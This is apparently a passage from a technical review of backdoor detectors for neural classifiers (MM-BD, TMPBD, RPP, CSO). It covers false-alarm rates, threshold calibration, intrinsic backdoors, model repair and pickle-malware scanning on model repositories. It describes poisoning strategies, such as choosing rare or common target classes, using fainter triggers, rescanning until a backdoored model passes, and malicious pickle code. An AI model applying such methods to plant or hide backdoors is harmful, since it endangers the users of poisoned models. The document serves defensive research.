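Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p$ is the probability of the target class on the triggered image, and $\bar{p}_t$ is an upper limit on the chance that a noisy copy without the trigger gets the target label. $\zeta$ is the detection threshold, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

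The proof does not support this statement. It assumes that the image's score is at most $\zeta$, which means that RPP detects it, and derives the inequality from that. This shows that every detected image satisfies the inequality, but not that RPP detects every image that satisfies it. The evidence for RPP's detection rate therefore comes from the experiments.

### RPP compared with other filters

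Lin and colleagues compared RPP with 12 other defences against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using step imbalance with one large class. Every attack had a success rate above 90%. The table gives true positive rates followed by false positive rates, both averaged here over the ten attacks. IBD-PSC scales up the network's parameters and checks whether a prediction stays the same.

| Method | Balanced | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 200 |
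|---|---|---|---|
| RPP | 95%, 9% | 71%, 13% | 59%, 13% |
| IBD-PSC | 91%, 10% | 63%, 19% | 43%, 24% |
| STRIP | 57%, 17% | 24%, 21% | 10%, 19% |
| Activation clustering | 66%, 11% | 15%, 2% | 0%, 2% |

RPP did best on average, but its detection rate fell by more than a third between balanced data and an imbalance ratio of 200. Its lead over IBD-PSC was small on balanced data and grew with the imbalance. Other methods sometimes did better against individual attacks. At a ratio of 100, SCALE-UP caught 76% of the samples poisoned by the Sleeper Agent attack, compared with 59% for RPP, but it flagged 42% of clean samples, while RPP flagged only 4%.

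Lin and colleagues describe IBD-PSC as relying on maximum-margin statistics, which does not match the method's full name, "parameter-oriented scaling consistency". The IBD-PSC results should not be taken as evidence about MM-BD.

The comparison also changes the amount of data along with the imbalance. To create a ratio of 200, the researchers kept 5,000 images in one class and cut the other nine to 25 each, so the training set shrank from 50,000 images to 5,225. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, which they used in several experiments, the number of poisoned images would fall from 150 to about 16. Some of the decline could come from having so few poisoned images to find. Testing on a balanced dataset of 5,225 images with 16 poisoned ones would separate the two effects.

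RPP would also remove many clean images from such a dataset. At a ratio of 200, it caught 83% of BadNets samples and flagged 14% of clean ones. If 16 images were poisoned, it would catch 13 of them and remove about 745 clean images. Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative reference images can concentrate these errors in rare classes, where losing even a few of 25 images matters.

The researchers also tested RPP on ten classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with a natural long tail. Across six attacks, RPP caught between 75% and 87% of poisoned samples and flagged between 11% and 24% of clean ones. These results are similar to those on the artificially imbalanced datasets, which suggests that the method does not depend on how the researchers created the imbalance.

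Correcting the imbalance during training did little to stop the attack. Logit adjustment compensates for the model's bias towards common classes by shifting each class's logit according to its frequency. At an imbalance ratio of 200, it lowered the success rate of BadNets only from 99.7% to 94.3%. Imbalance also helped an attacker who knew about RPP and used a fainter trigger with more poisoned samples. RPP detected 99.7% of these samples on balanced data but only 46.5% at a ratio of 200.

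### When the target class is rare

An attacker can also choose a rare class as the target. Pang and colleagues tested this on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 (imbalance ratio 50) and CIFAR-100 (imbalance ratio 10). They divided the classes into common, medium and rare thirds, and combined each attack with a training method designed for long-tailed data. The table shows the attack success rates for common and rare targets. WaNet and the input-aware attack relabel the poisoned images, while the label-consistent and sinusoidal attacks are clean-label attacks.

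| Attack | CIFAR-10, common | CIFAR-10, rare | CIFAR-100, common | CIFAR-100, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 95.1% | 96.6% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Input-aware | 93.5% | 93.9% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Label-consistent | 86.7% | 33.7% | 41.0% | 4.6% |
| Sinusoidal | 90.8% | 41.4% | 95.5% | 90.1% |

Clean-label attacks work less well when the target class is rare, because they poison only images from that class and there are few of them. Pang and colleagues conclude that traditional clean-label attacks are impractical against rare classes, and that this is especially clear on CIFAR-100. The sinusoidal attack is an exception and still succeeded 90% of the time on that dataset.

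Attacks that relabel images can take them from every class, so they do not have this problem. The long-tailed CIFAR-10 set has about 14,000 images, only 100 of them in the rarest class. If an attacker poisoned 10% of the set and relabelled those images as that class, about 1,400 of its 1,500 images would carry the trigger. Pang and colleagues suggest that this makes the link between trigger and label easier to learn. Their results support this only slightly, as WaNet gained 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on CIFAR-100.

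Lin and colleagues found that attackers gain a clear advantage by targeting the largest class, which seems to conflict with Pang and colleagues' result. But Lin and colleagues used very few poisoned images, so the network's existing bias made a large difference. In Pang and colleagues' study, the attacker controlled the whole training process and the relabelling attacks already succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the choice of target could make little difference.

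A rare target class could be easier or harder for a maximum-margin detector to find. It would consist almost entirely of triggered examples, which should give it a large margin, but a common class might also have an inflated margin and compete with it. TMPBD caught most attacks on the uneven N-Caltech101, but 10% poison made the target classes about as large as the largest natural class, or larger. With 2% poison, an average target class would have about 260 recordings, while the aeroplane class would have nearly 800. Li and colleagues did not test TMPBD at such a low rate, which an attacker would have good reason to use if they wanted a common class to mask the target.

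## Why clean models are flagged

Clean models can trigger alarms even when their training data are balanced. With a threshold of 0.05, MM-BD and TMPBD should each flag 5% of clean models. Wang and colleagues report that MM-BD flagged 11.3% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all the same size. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, TMPBD flagged 10% of clean models on DVS128-Gesture and N-Caltech101, and 20% on CIFAR10-DVS.

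The 11.3% figure may be a misprint. Wang and colleagues trained 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, and no whole number of alarms out of 30 gives 11.3%. Their main results imply four alarms, or 13.3%. Even if the true false-positive rate were 5%, four or more alarms among 30 clean models would occur about 6% of the time, so this result alone doesn't show that the threshold is inaccurate. Across their four datasets, MM-BD flagged seven of 100 clean models, which is close to 5%.

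A later test by Yang and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained ten clean models on each of three datasets and ran MM-BD five times on each model. It raised false alarms in 14% of runs on CIFAR-10, 24% on GTSRB and 22% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, or 20% overall. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, a result this high would occur in about one in 300 such tests, even counting the five runs on each model as one. The three researchers were presenting an improved version of MM-BD, but two of them had helped develop the original, so they probably ran it correctly.

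The percentages correspond to 7, 12 and 11 alarms out of 50 runs. None of these is a multiple of five, so on each dataset at least one clean model must have passed some scans and failed others. The scans differed only in the random starting points of the search.

### Where the p-value goes wrong

The p-value is accurate only if the fitted Gamma distribution describes the margins of clean classes. With ten classes, the detector fits the distribution to only nine margins, and leaving out the largest biases the fit. Wang and colleagues blame the small number of values for the false alarms on CIFAR-10, but having more classes does not reliably reduce false alarms. In Yang and colleagues' test, the datasets with about 40 classes had higher false positive rates than the one with ten, though class imbalance may have contributed to the rate on GTSRB.

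The detector also assumes that clean margins follow a Gamma distribution. Extra classes improve the estimates of the mean and spread, but they also make the test more sensitive to an error in this assumed shape. Suppose clean margins follow a lognormal distribution, which has a slightly heavier right tail, with the mean of 2 and standard deviation of 0.4 from the earlier example. A detector that assumed a Gamma distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation would flag about 7% of clean models with ten classes and 11% with 101. The rate rises because the alarm level lies further out in the tail when there are more classes, and the two distributions differ most there.

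The test also assumes that the margins of all classes are drawn from one distribution, although some classes have much more distinctive features than others. If one class in a ten-class dataset naturally has a margin of about 3.5 while the others average 2, it will exceed the alarm level of 3.2 in most clean models. Yang and colleagues identify such strong natural features as a cause of false positives. These errors would recur in new models trained on the same data.

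### Lowering the threshold

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors, as both Wang et al. and Li et al. report. Each table cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

| Detector and dataset | Threshold 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD, CIFAR-10 | 91.3%, 11.3% | 88.0%, 11.3% | 85.3%, 6.7% | 82.3%, 0% |
| TMPBD, DVS128-Gesture | 100%, 20% | 95%, 20% | 90%, 10% | 85%, 10% |
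| TMPBD, CIFAR10-DVS | 100%, 20% | 100%, 10% | 100%, 10% | 95%, 10% |
| TMPBD, N-Caltech101 | 95%, 10% | 95%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 90%, 0% |

Lowering MM-BD's threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 eliminated the false alarms but doubled the missed backdoors, from about 26 to 53 of 300 attacked models. The false positive rate of zero comes from only 30 clean models, so the true rate could be as high as 12%.

TMPBD's false positive rates are much less certain, because each comes from only ten clean models. The table shows a false positive rate of 20% on DVS128-Gesture at the 0.05 threshold, whereas the paper's main results show 10% at the same threshold. Li and colleagues do not explain this difference of one model, but a repeat scan with different random starts could account for it. The true positive rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that they come from 20 attacked models per dataset instead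 of the 30 in the main experiment.

Despite the small sample, the table shows that TMPBD's p-values are inaccurate. A threshold of 0.01 should flag about one clean model in 100, but it flagged three of 30. If the p-values were accurate, three or more false alarms among 30 clean models would occur only about 0.3% of the time. Two of the flagged models had p-values below 0.005, so a slightly stricter threshold would still flag them, and a threshold low enough to remove the last false alarms would also miss real backdoors. On DVS128-Gesture, the strictest threshold missed three of the 20 attacked models and still flagged a clean one.

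Li and colleagues suggest that users solve the problem by choosing a threshold for each dataset. Their main example is CIFAR10-DVS, where a threshold of 0.02 halved the false positive rate without missing any attacks. This improvement also comes from just one clean model no longer being flagged.

To find that 0.02 works better than 0.05, a user needs labelled clean and backdoored models for the same task, which TMPBD's threat model rules out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tuning requires extra knowledge and point out that defenders were often given it in earlier research. But the tuned results then apply to a better-equipped user than the one TMPBD is meant for.

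Choosing a threshold on the same models used to score the detector also makes it look better than it is. Suppose someone tests ten clean models and sets the threshold just below their lowest p-value. The measured false positive rate is then zero. But the next clean model is as likely as any of the ten to have the lowest p-value of all 11, so the detector has a one in 11 chance (about 9%) of flagging it.

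### Calibrating on separate models

A sounder procedure uses one group of models to set the threshold and another to measure how well it works:

1. Train a group of clean models with the architecture, data and training method of the models that the detector will check, using different random seeds.
2. Scan each one and sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the acceptable false positive rate $\alpha$, and set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest p-value, where $k$ comes from the formula below.
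4. Measure the true and false positive rates on new attacked and clean models that played no part in the first three steps.

For $n$ calibration models, the formula is:

$$k = \lfloor \alpha (n + 1) \rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. A new clean model is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n + 1$ models, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds even if the Gamma distribution is wrong, because only the order of the p-values matters. Wang and colleagues mention this kind of threshold, called a conformal threshold, as an option for users who have clean models.

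This procedure requires at least 19 clean models to achieve a 5% rate, since $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. Li and colleagues trained ten per dataset, so $k$ would be zero and no threshold could guarantee that rate. Training and scanning 19 gesture models would take about 10.5 hours at the speeds they report.

The guarantee also holds only on average across many possible calibration groups. With 19 models per group, about one group in 20 would give a threshold with an actual false positive rate above 15%. With 99 models, about one group in 20 would give a rate above about 9%, but the work would take 55 hours.

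Setting this threshold doesn't require attacked models, which are needed only to measure how many backdoors it misses. Choosing $\alpha$ by weighing missed backdoors against false alarms requires two separate groups of attacked models, one for making that choice and one for the final test.

The clean models used to set a detector's threshold must also resemble the model under inspection. Khilar, whose detector examines a language model's weights, set its threshold on held-out clean models. The detector then wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with a different learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor. Six models are too few to estimate the false positive rate after rescaling, but the two false alarms show that a harmless difference in training can cause a clean model to be flagged.

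A user with one downloaded model could not run this procedure, but a model repository or research group could run it once for each common architecture and publish the thresholds. Users would then have to trust that the provider had trained the model in the usual way.

### Intrinsic backdoors

Detectors sometimes flag a clean model because it responds to a natural feature as it would to a trigger. Such a feature is called an intrinsic backdoor. If every example of a class contains nearly the same small feature, the network can overfit to it as it would to a trigger, which inflates the margin of that class.

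Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier meant to recognise whether an input contains a backdoor pattern. It should answer "yes" whenever the pattern is present. This behaviour is correct, but a detector finds that one small pattern reliably produces one class.

In N-MNIST, the few pixels that identify a digit can act like a small trigger. Li and colleagues state that TMPBD cannot distinguish this effect from a planted backdoor. In a model with a real backdoor, the large natural margins can also hide the target class, which may be why TMPBD missed attacks on N-MNIST in Miah and colleagues' test.

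TMPBD reached its best score on N-MNIST, 97%, only after a search over its settings. Li and colleagues suggest that during the search, a planted backdoor's margin may grow at a different rate from a natural feature's. If so, stopping at the right moment could separate the two even when their final margins are similar.

This is an interesting lead, but Li and colleagues chose the settings on the same networks they used to measure the score. A user would also need to know the right settings in advance, since stopping too early or too late would change whether a network is flagged.

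Intrinsic backdoors also occur outside image data. Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on classifiers for point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. Earlier research had found that even clean point-cloud classifiers can have a universal pattern that causes misclassifications. MM-BD wrongly flagged two of ten clean models and missed three of ten attacked ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest that intrinsic backdoors are the reason. It correctly classified all ten clean and all ten attacked models for spoken commands. The samples are too small to show that the two kinds of data differ, but intrinsic backdoors would be expected to cause both false alarms and missed attacks.

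### A clean model with one inflated margin

Wang and colleagues also showed directly that a large margin can exist without any trigger. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but changed the training objective to reward a large maximum margin for the class "truck":

$$\min_{\phi} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathcal{L}(f_\phi(x), y) - \beta \max_x \left[ g_t(x) - \max_{k \neq t} g_k(x) \right]$$

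The first term is the ordinary training loss for a network with weights $\phi$ on the dataset $D$. The second is the maximum margin of the chosen class $t$. This term is subtracted, so training increases the margin as it minimises the whole expression. The weight $\beta$ was only $10^{-5}$, and the network's accuracy was 91.42%, similar to that of ordinary clean models.

MM-BD flagged this clean model with a p-value of $1.2 \times 10^{-11}$, while the attacked model from the class-balanced control experiment had a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$. The clean model looked far more suspicious than a model with a real backdoor, and a threshold low enough to pass it would also have passed the attacked model. An extremely low p-value is strong evidence that one class has an unusual margin, but not that a backdoor caused it.

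Wang and colleagues argue that an honest developer would have no reason to train a model this way. That makes this exact case unlikely. But developers can inflate a margin unintentionally, for example by training on data with one very uniform class, and the detector cannot distinguish the two causes.

### Natural triggers in downloaded models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural triggers in 56 models downloaded from the internet, all trained normally on clean data. They looked for natural equivalents of 20 known types of planted backdoor. A trigger counted only if it changed the model's prediction on most inputs of the chosen kind without changing what a person would see in them. The requirement to work on most inputs distinguishes natural triggers from ordinary adversarial examples, where an attacker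 usually designs a separate change for each input.

The researchers found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. One image classifier assigned 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class when a patch covered 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

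These results are a serious problem for any detector that treats a small, effective trigger as proof of an attack. The better such a detector is at finding triggers, the more clean models it could flag. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315, so their limited search may have prevented many false alarms.

A maximum-margin detector is less likely to flag a clean model because of natural triggers, since it raises an alarm only if one class stands out from the others. If several classes have natural triggers of similar strength, their margins may all be large and none will look unusual. This may be why MM-BD flagged none of the 30 clean CIFAR-100 models, even if those models, like the ones Tao and colleagues examined, had natural triggers.

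Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and less to the architecture and training procedure. Reese and colleagues describe similar "natural Trojans". If nearly all training photographs of cows show grass, for example, a model may learn to associate grass with cows. An attacker could exploit this shortcut without having tampered with the training data.

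Deliberately planted triggers do not have to look artificial. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) used backdoors triggered by objects that already appear in ordinary photographs, and the resulting models had high accuracy on both clean and triggered images. A person who reconstructed one of these triggers would see only an everyday object, so a trigger's appearance is a poor guide to whether someone planted it.

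An alarm caused by a natural trigger is false if the detector is meant to show whether someone attacked the model, but may be correct if it is meant to show whether an attacker could exploit the model. Tao and colleagues found that retraining could remove the natural backdoors they studied while reducing accuracy by less than two percentage points. A study that counts every alarm on a clean model as a mistake may therefore understate how useful the detector is for finding weaknesses. The study still correctly measures how often the detector would wrongly suggest that a provider had planted a backdoor.

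### Suppressing natural features

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent these false alarms by changing the search instead of the threshold. Their method, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), searches for a large margin while avoiding the class's normal features.

In a linear classifier, for example, the weights of a clean class are built from its own training examples, so an input that has nothing in common with those examples gets a score of zero for that class. The weights of an attacker's target class also contain a part learned from the trigger, which can give a high score to an input that has none of the class's ordinary features.

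For a deep network, CSO first uses ten clean images per class to learn which internal features the network relies on to recognise that class. It then maximises the margin minus a penalty:

$$g_t(x) - \max_{k \neq t} g_k(x) - \lambda C_t(x)$$

Here $C_t(x)$ measures how closely the internal features of the synthetic input $x$ resemble the normal features of class $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The table shows how adding CSO changed the false positive rates of three detectors. PT-RED searches for the smallest change to an image that would produce the target class.

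| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet, 40 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 14% → 4% | 24% → 14% | 22% → 12% |
| Neural Cleanse | 28% → 30% | 38% → 26% | 90% → 72% |
| PT-RED | 38% → 28% | 58% → 34% | 0% → 0% |

Suppressing natural features lowered MM-BD's false positive rate by ten percentage points on every dataset and raised its detection rate for most kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, the detection rate for a patch trigger with a single source class rose from 66% to 96%. A stricter threshold could not have improved both rates, so the suppression must have made attacked and clean models easier to tell apart.

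MM-BD's remaining false positive rates on GTSRB and TinyImageNet are more than twice the nominal 5%, but some newer detectors did worse. UNICORN flagged about half of the clean models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. BTI-DBF, which tries to learn how the attacker adds the trigger, initially flagged every clean model. After Yang and colleagues gave it a stricter decision rule, it still flagged 60% of them on CIFAR-10 and all of them on GTSRB.

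CSO requires clean, labelled images from every class, so it loses MM-BD's advantage of needing no data. A TMPBD user would have to collect event recordings before the scan, which Li and colleagues assume is impossible. The published tests also cover only conventional networks. In a spiking network, the user would first have to choose which internal quantity to compare, such as firing rates or membrane potentials.

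*CSO-LLM* applies the same idea to language models that classify text. It argues that clean classes can rarely reach a large margin once the search suppresses their natural features, so a fixed threshold can replace the p-value when there are only a few classes.

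## What false alarms cost model providers and users

TMPBD had a false positive rate of 10% to 20% on clean networks. At that rate, nearly every alarm is false if backdoors are rare, though the rate would matter little if most downloaded models carried a backdoor. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models in a repository are backdoored. A detector that catches all 10 and flags 10% of the 9,990 clean models raises 999 false alarms, so only 1% of its 1,009 alarms are correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% leaves about 100 false alarms, and about 9% of all alarms are then correct.

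For a base rate $\pi$, a true positive rate $T$ and a false positive rate $F$, the calculation is:

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1 - \pi) F}$$

There appears to be no reliable estimate of how many public models have backdoored weights, so the rate of one in 1,000 is only illustrative. At that rate, an alarm from the first detector raises the chance that a model has a backdoor from 0.1% to 1%. This is a good reason to inspect the model more closely but a weak reason to reject it.

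### Test sets with too many backdoors

Test sets contain far more backdoors than this. In the main TMPBD experiment, 90 of 120 networks were backdoored, as were about half of TrojAI's models and 47 of the 60 models used to test Microsoft's scanner. The table applies TMPBD's measured error rates to its own test set and to the imaginary repository. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate.

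| Measure | 90 of 120 backdoored | 10 of 10,000 backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| Precision | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The same detector's precision and F1 are excellent in the test but very low in the repository. Accuracy falls less but is even more misleading, because a program that called every model clean would be 99.9% accurate in the repository. The true positive rate, false positive rate and ROC-AUC don't depend on the proportion of models that are backdoored, so they are safer to carry over from a test. However, readers have to supply the base rate themselves to work out how many alarms would be correct.

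If one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of all alarms to be right. To show with 95% confidence that a detector has a rate this low, researchers would have to test about 3,700 clean models without an alarm. At the speeds that Li and colleagues report for gesture networks, training and scanning those models would take one graphics card about 85 days.

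### What an honest provider can do

Li and colleagues expect a user who gets an alarm to switch to another model if one is available. The provider of a clean model then loses a user, and if the alarm is public, other people may suspect that the provider planted a backdoor.

A provider whose clean model is flagged will find it hard to prove that the model has no backdoor. A second scan may clear it, since MM-BD sometimes gave different results for the same clean model on different runs. But a malicious provider could also request new scans until a backdoored model passed. Training a new model on the same data may not help if a naturally distinctive class caused the alarm.

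Publishing the training data would let others search it for triggers and retrain the model. Li and colleagues assume that providers share only the weights, because event recordings from critical fields are scarce and sensitive. The position paper *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes verifiable claims about how developers trained and released a model. These claims might show that a provider used the stated data and code, but they could not rule out that somebody had already poisoned the data.

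### Repairing a model that may be clean

A user who can't replace a flagged model has to repair it or accept the risk. Li and colleagues' repair method, NDSBM, cannot limit how strongly neurons respond, as MM-BM does, because a spiking neuron's output is already either 0 or 1. It instead sets a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on the input $X_t$ to neurons in the early part of each block of layers:

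$$H_t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\right) V_{t-1} + \frac{\max(l, \min(u, X_t)) + V_{\text{reset}}}{\tau}$$

With $\tau = 2$, a resting value of 0 and a threshold of 1, an input of 3 makes a neuron fire immediately. Capping the input at 1.5 delays the spike to the second time step, and capping it at 0.9 prevents the spike. The idea is that a trigger drives some early neurons more strongly than ordinary recordings do, and these small excesses add up to an inflated membrane potential at the output.

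The limits start so wide that they change nothing. An optimiser then narrows them while trying to keep the output potentials on clean recordings as they were. (The published formula subtracts the square of the old potential from the square of the new one, which would reward any drop in potential. The accompanying explanation suggests that the researchers meant the square of the difference.)

Li and colleagues tested NDSBM on DVS128-Gesture, with ten networks per condition. The repair used about two-thirds of the test recordings, leaving roughly 100 for measuring the results. The table gives clean accuracy and then, for attacked networks, the attack success rate.

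| Repair | Clean networks | Static trigger | Moving trigger | Dynamic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.2%, 100% | 84.7%, 100% |
| NDSBM | 72.5% | 72.2%, 30% | 83.4%, 30% | 89.9%, 8% |
| TMPBD, then NDSBM | 97.1% | 96.3%, 20% | 95.9%, 38% | 92.1%, 3% |
| Upper limit only | 83.1% | 84.4%, 86% | 89.3%, 76% | 88.8%, 19% |
| Fine-tuning with labels | 64.6% | 56.3%, 4% | 70.3%, 6% | 88.5%, 3% |

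NDSBM raised a clean network's error rate from about one gesture in 40 to more than one in four. Using only an upper limit did less damage but left the static trigger working 86% of the time. Fine-tuning, which needs labelled recordings, weakened the static and moving triggers most but did even more harm to clean networks.

The combined defence avoids most of this damage, because the repaired network handles only recordings that the original network assigns to the suspected class. Clean networks averaged 97.06% accuracy under the combined defence, down from 97.65%, but this average may understate the harm from a false alarm. In the main experiment, TMPBD flagged one of the ten clean gesture networks. If the combined defence left the other nine unchanged, the flagged network must have lost about six percentage points to produce the average loss of 0.59. Nearly all the new mistakes would affect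 a single class. In an entry system where the suspected class is "authorised", they would affect the people the system is supposed to let in.

The combined defence also left many backdoors working. On average, static triggers still succeeded 19.94% of the time and moving triggers 38.12%. The standard deviations were 26 and 35 percentage points, so the repair nearly removed the backdoor from some networks and left it largely intact in others.

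Li and colleagues present the combination as a way to lower attack success further, from 8.44% to 2.81% for dynamic triggers, but the combination itself can't explain this improvement. Before the repair, every triggered recording got the target label, so if TMPBD identified the right class, all of them went to the repaired network, as they do when NDSBM works alone. For moving triggers, attack success was higher with the combination than without it. Both differences probably come from variation between repair runs.

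### Accuracy lost when there is no attack

Other defences can do more damage than NDSBM. Abad and colleagues surveyed backdoor defences and found that most papers do not discuss what a defence does to a clean model, so they also ran the defences on clean data. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies, averaged over the network types on which each defence finished.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
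|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| ABL | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| PDB | 71.6% | Did not finish |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% |

Ten of the 13 defences tested on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. On ImageNet-1K, seven of the ten defences with results left accuracy at 31% or less, and three of those left it at 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. BadExpert appears to improve accuracy, probably because it failed to run on some of the weaker networks and its average excludes them.

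BadExpert and ABL kept their accuracy on clean data but offered little protection on ImageNet-1K. Attacks still succeeded at least 57% of the time with BadExpert. ABL's accuracy fell to 0.2% or less once the data contained any poison.

Many of these defences act during training or filter inputs, and a user may apply them as a precaution, without any alarm. The loss then affects everyone who uses the defence. Running a detector first can limit the loss to flagged models, but only if the detector's false positive rate is low.

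### How repositories handle alarms about malicious code

Most evidence about false alarms in practice comes from scanning for malicious code, which is a different problem from finding backdoors in weights. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the model. Loading a pickle file runs those instructions, so an attacker can add some that steal data or take over the computer. A backdoored model can pass every code scan because a backdoor in the weights needs no such code. The weights in a file that contains malicious code may also be clean. The error rates of code scanners therefore can't be used to judge how accurate MM-BD or TMPBD is, but they show what happens when a repository checks models on a large scale.

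Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, scans every file each time its owner uploads a change. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a single unsafe file triggers a warning to users, and the owner should remove the file. The site also lists the functions each pickle file imports (Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*) and shows results from outside security companies. One of these, Protect AI, had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models (Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*). Of five repositories compared in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), only Hugging Face documented any scanning.

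Hugging Face labels a model "Safe" if no scan finds a problem, so the false alarms of different scanners add up. If four scanners each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files, and their mistakes were independent, about 19% of harmless files would fail at least one scan.

The software company JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning, and reported that more than 96% were false positives. JFrog was introducing a competing scanner at the time, but later research also found false positives. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected scan results for 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe", and manual inspection found nothing malicious in any of them.

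JFrog's 96% is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless files that caused an alarm. A scanner with a very low false positive rate can still raise only false alarms if malicious files are rare enough. The 21 alarms that Qin and colleagues checked were all false, but they made up only 0.24% of the scanned files. A further 2,998 files, about a third of those scanned, had the milder label "caution".

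Measured false positive rates vary widely between scanners. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the tool behind Hugging Face's scan, wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files (25.4%). Most of these files had no valid scan result on Hugging Face, so they may not be typical. Fickling, another scanner, flagged 99.6% of harmless files with its default list of permitted functions. Its maker, Trail of Bits, had reported in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that the scanner passed 99% of safe files with a new list designed for machine learning, so the list evidently mattered far more than the choice of scanner.

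A scanner can also have a low false-alarm rate while leaving some files unjudged. In *Beyond F1* (2026), the scanner ModelScan raised no false alarms on 65 harmless examples, but it reached a verdict on only 45 of them.

### Who reviews an alarm, and how providers appeal

Scanners often flag getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, because attackers can use it to reach dangerous commands. Ordinary object-detection models use it too, which causes many false alarms. Deciding whether an alarm is correct requires checking how the file uses the function.

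JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes an automated second check that analyses the code in each flagged model, and warns that Hugging Face's danger label does not always match whether a model is malicious. Scanners often give little help to people who review alarms themselves. Qin and colleagues point out that PickleScan and ModelScan report only that a file contains a dangerous import, without showing how it is used, while Fickling prints so much detail that the important part is hard to find. Their own scanner, DITTO, extracts the suspicious steps and asks a language model to judge them. It flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless models and all 92 malicious ones.

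A person reviewing a model's weights would have less evidence than a person reviewing code, who could read a line and find it harmless. TMPBD provides only a suspected class, a p-value and a synthetic input.

Providers may not know how to contest a label. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owner of several models from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, asked how to report a suspected false positive. The person who replied was unsure of the procedure and quoted a documentation page that gives an email address.

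Other providers appeal directly to their users. The developer Bingsu added a note to a model's page explaining that getattr had caused the "unsafe" label and that an official library had created the files. Palo Alto Networks' *Bingsu / adetailer*, a public scan record, still listed one of the developer's models as "Unsafe" in November 2024. Bingsu's explanation is plausible, since most of the 21 harmless files that Qin and colleagues inspected used getattr for the same reason. But a malicious provider could write the same note, so users have to decide whether to trust the provider.

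Some users never see such a note because their employer's software blocks the model first. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example company policy that rejects any model without a completed scan and a "SAFE" result. Under this policy, a provider can lose users because of a false alarm or an unfinished scan.

Frequent false alarms can also make real threats harder to notice. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and argues that this leads people to ignore the label. Another model with the same label contained code that started the Windows calculator, which was harmless but showed that the file could run any command.

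### Choosing a threshold by cost

A missed threat can do much more harm than a false alarm. Malicious code may give an attacker control of the user's computer, and JFrog announced that its scanner had found 25 previously unknown malicious models. The harm from a backdoor in the weights depends on what the model is used for. A backdoor in a gesture-controlled game is a nuisance, but one in a face recognition system could let an intruder into a building.

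Let $M$ be the cost of a missed backdoor and $A$ the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of errors per scanned model is:

$$\pi (1 - T) M + (1 - \pi) F A$$

A looser threshold raises the true positive rate by $\Delta T$ and the false positive rate by $\Delta F$. It lowers the expected cost if:

$$\frac{M}{A} > \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\Delta F}{\Delta T}$$

In Li and colleagues' threshold results, for example, TMPBD caught 90% of attacked networks and flagged 6.7% of clean ones at a threshold of 0.005, averaged over the three datasets. The averages were 96.7% and 13.3% at 0.02, and 98.3% and 16.7% at 0.05. The table shows how many times as much a missed backdoor must cost as a false alarm before each choice is worthwhile, ignoring the cost of the scan.

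| Base rate | Scanning at 0.005 beats not scanning | 0.02 beats 0.005 | 0.05 beats 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 74 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.7 | 9 | 18 |
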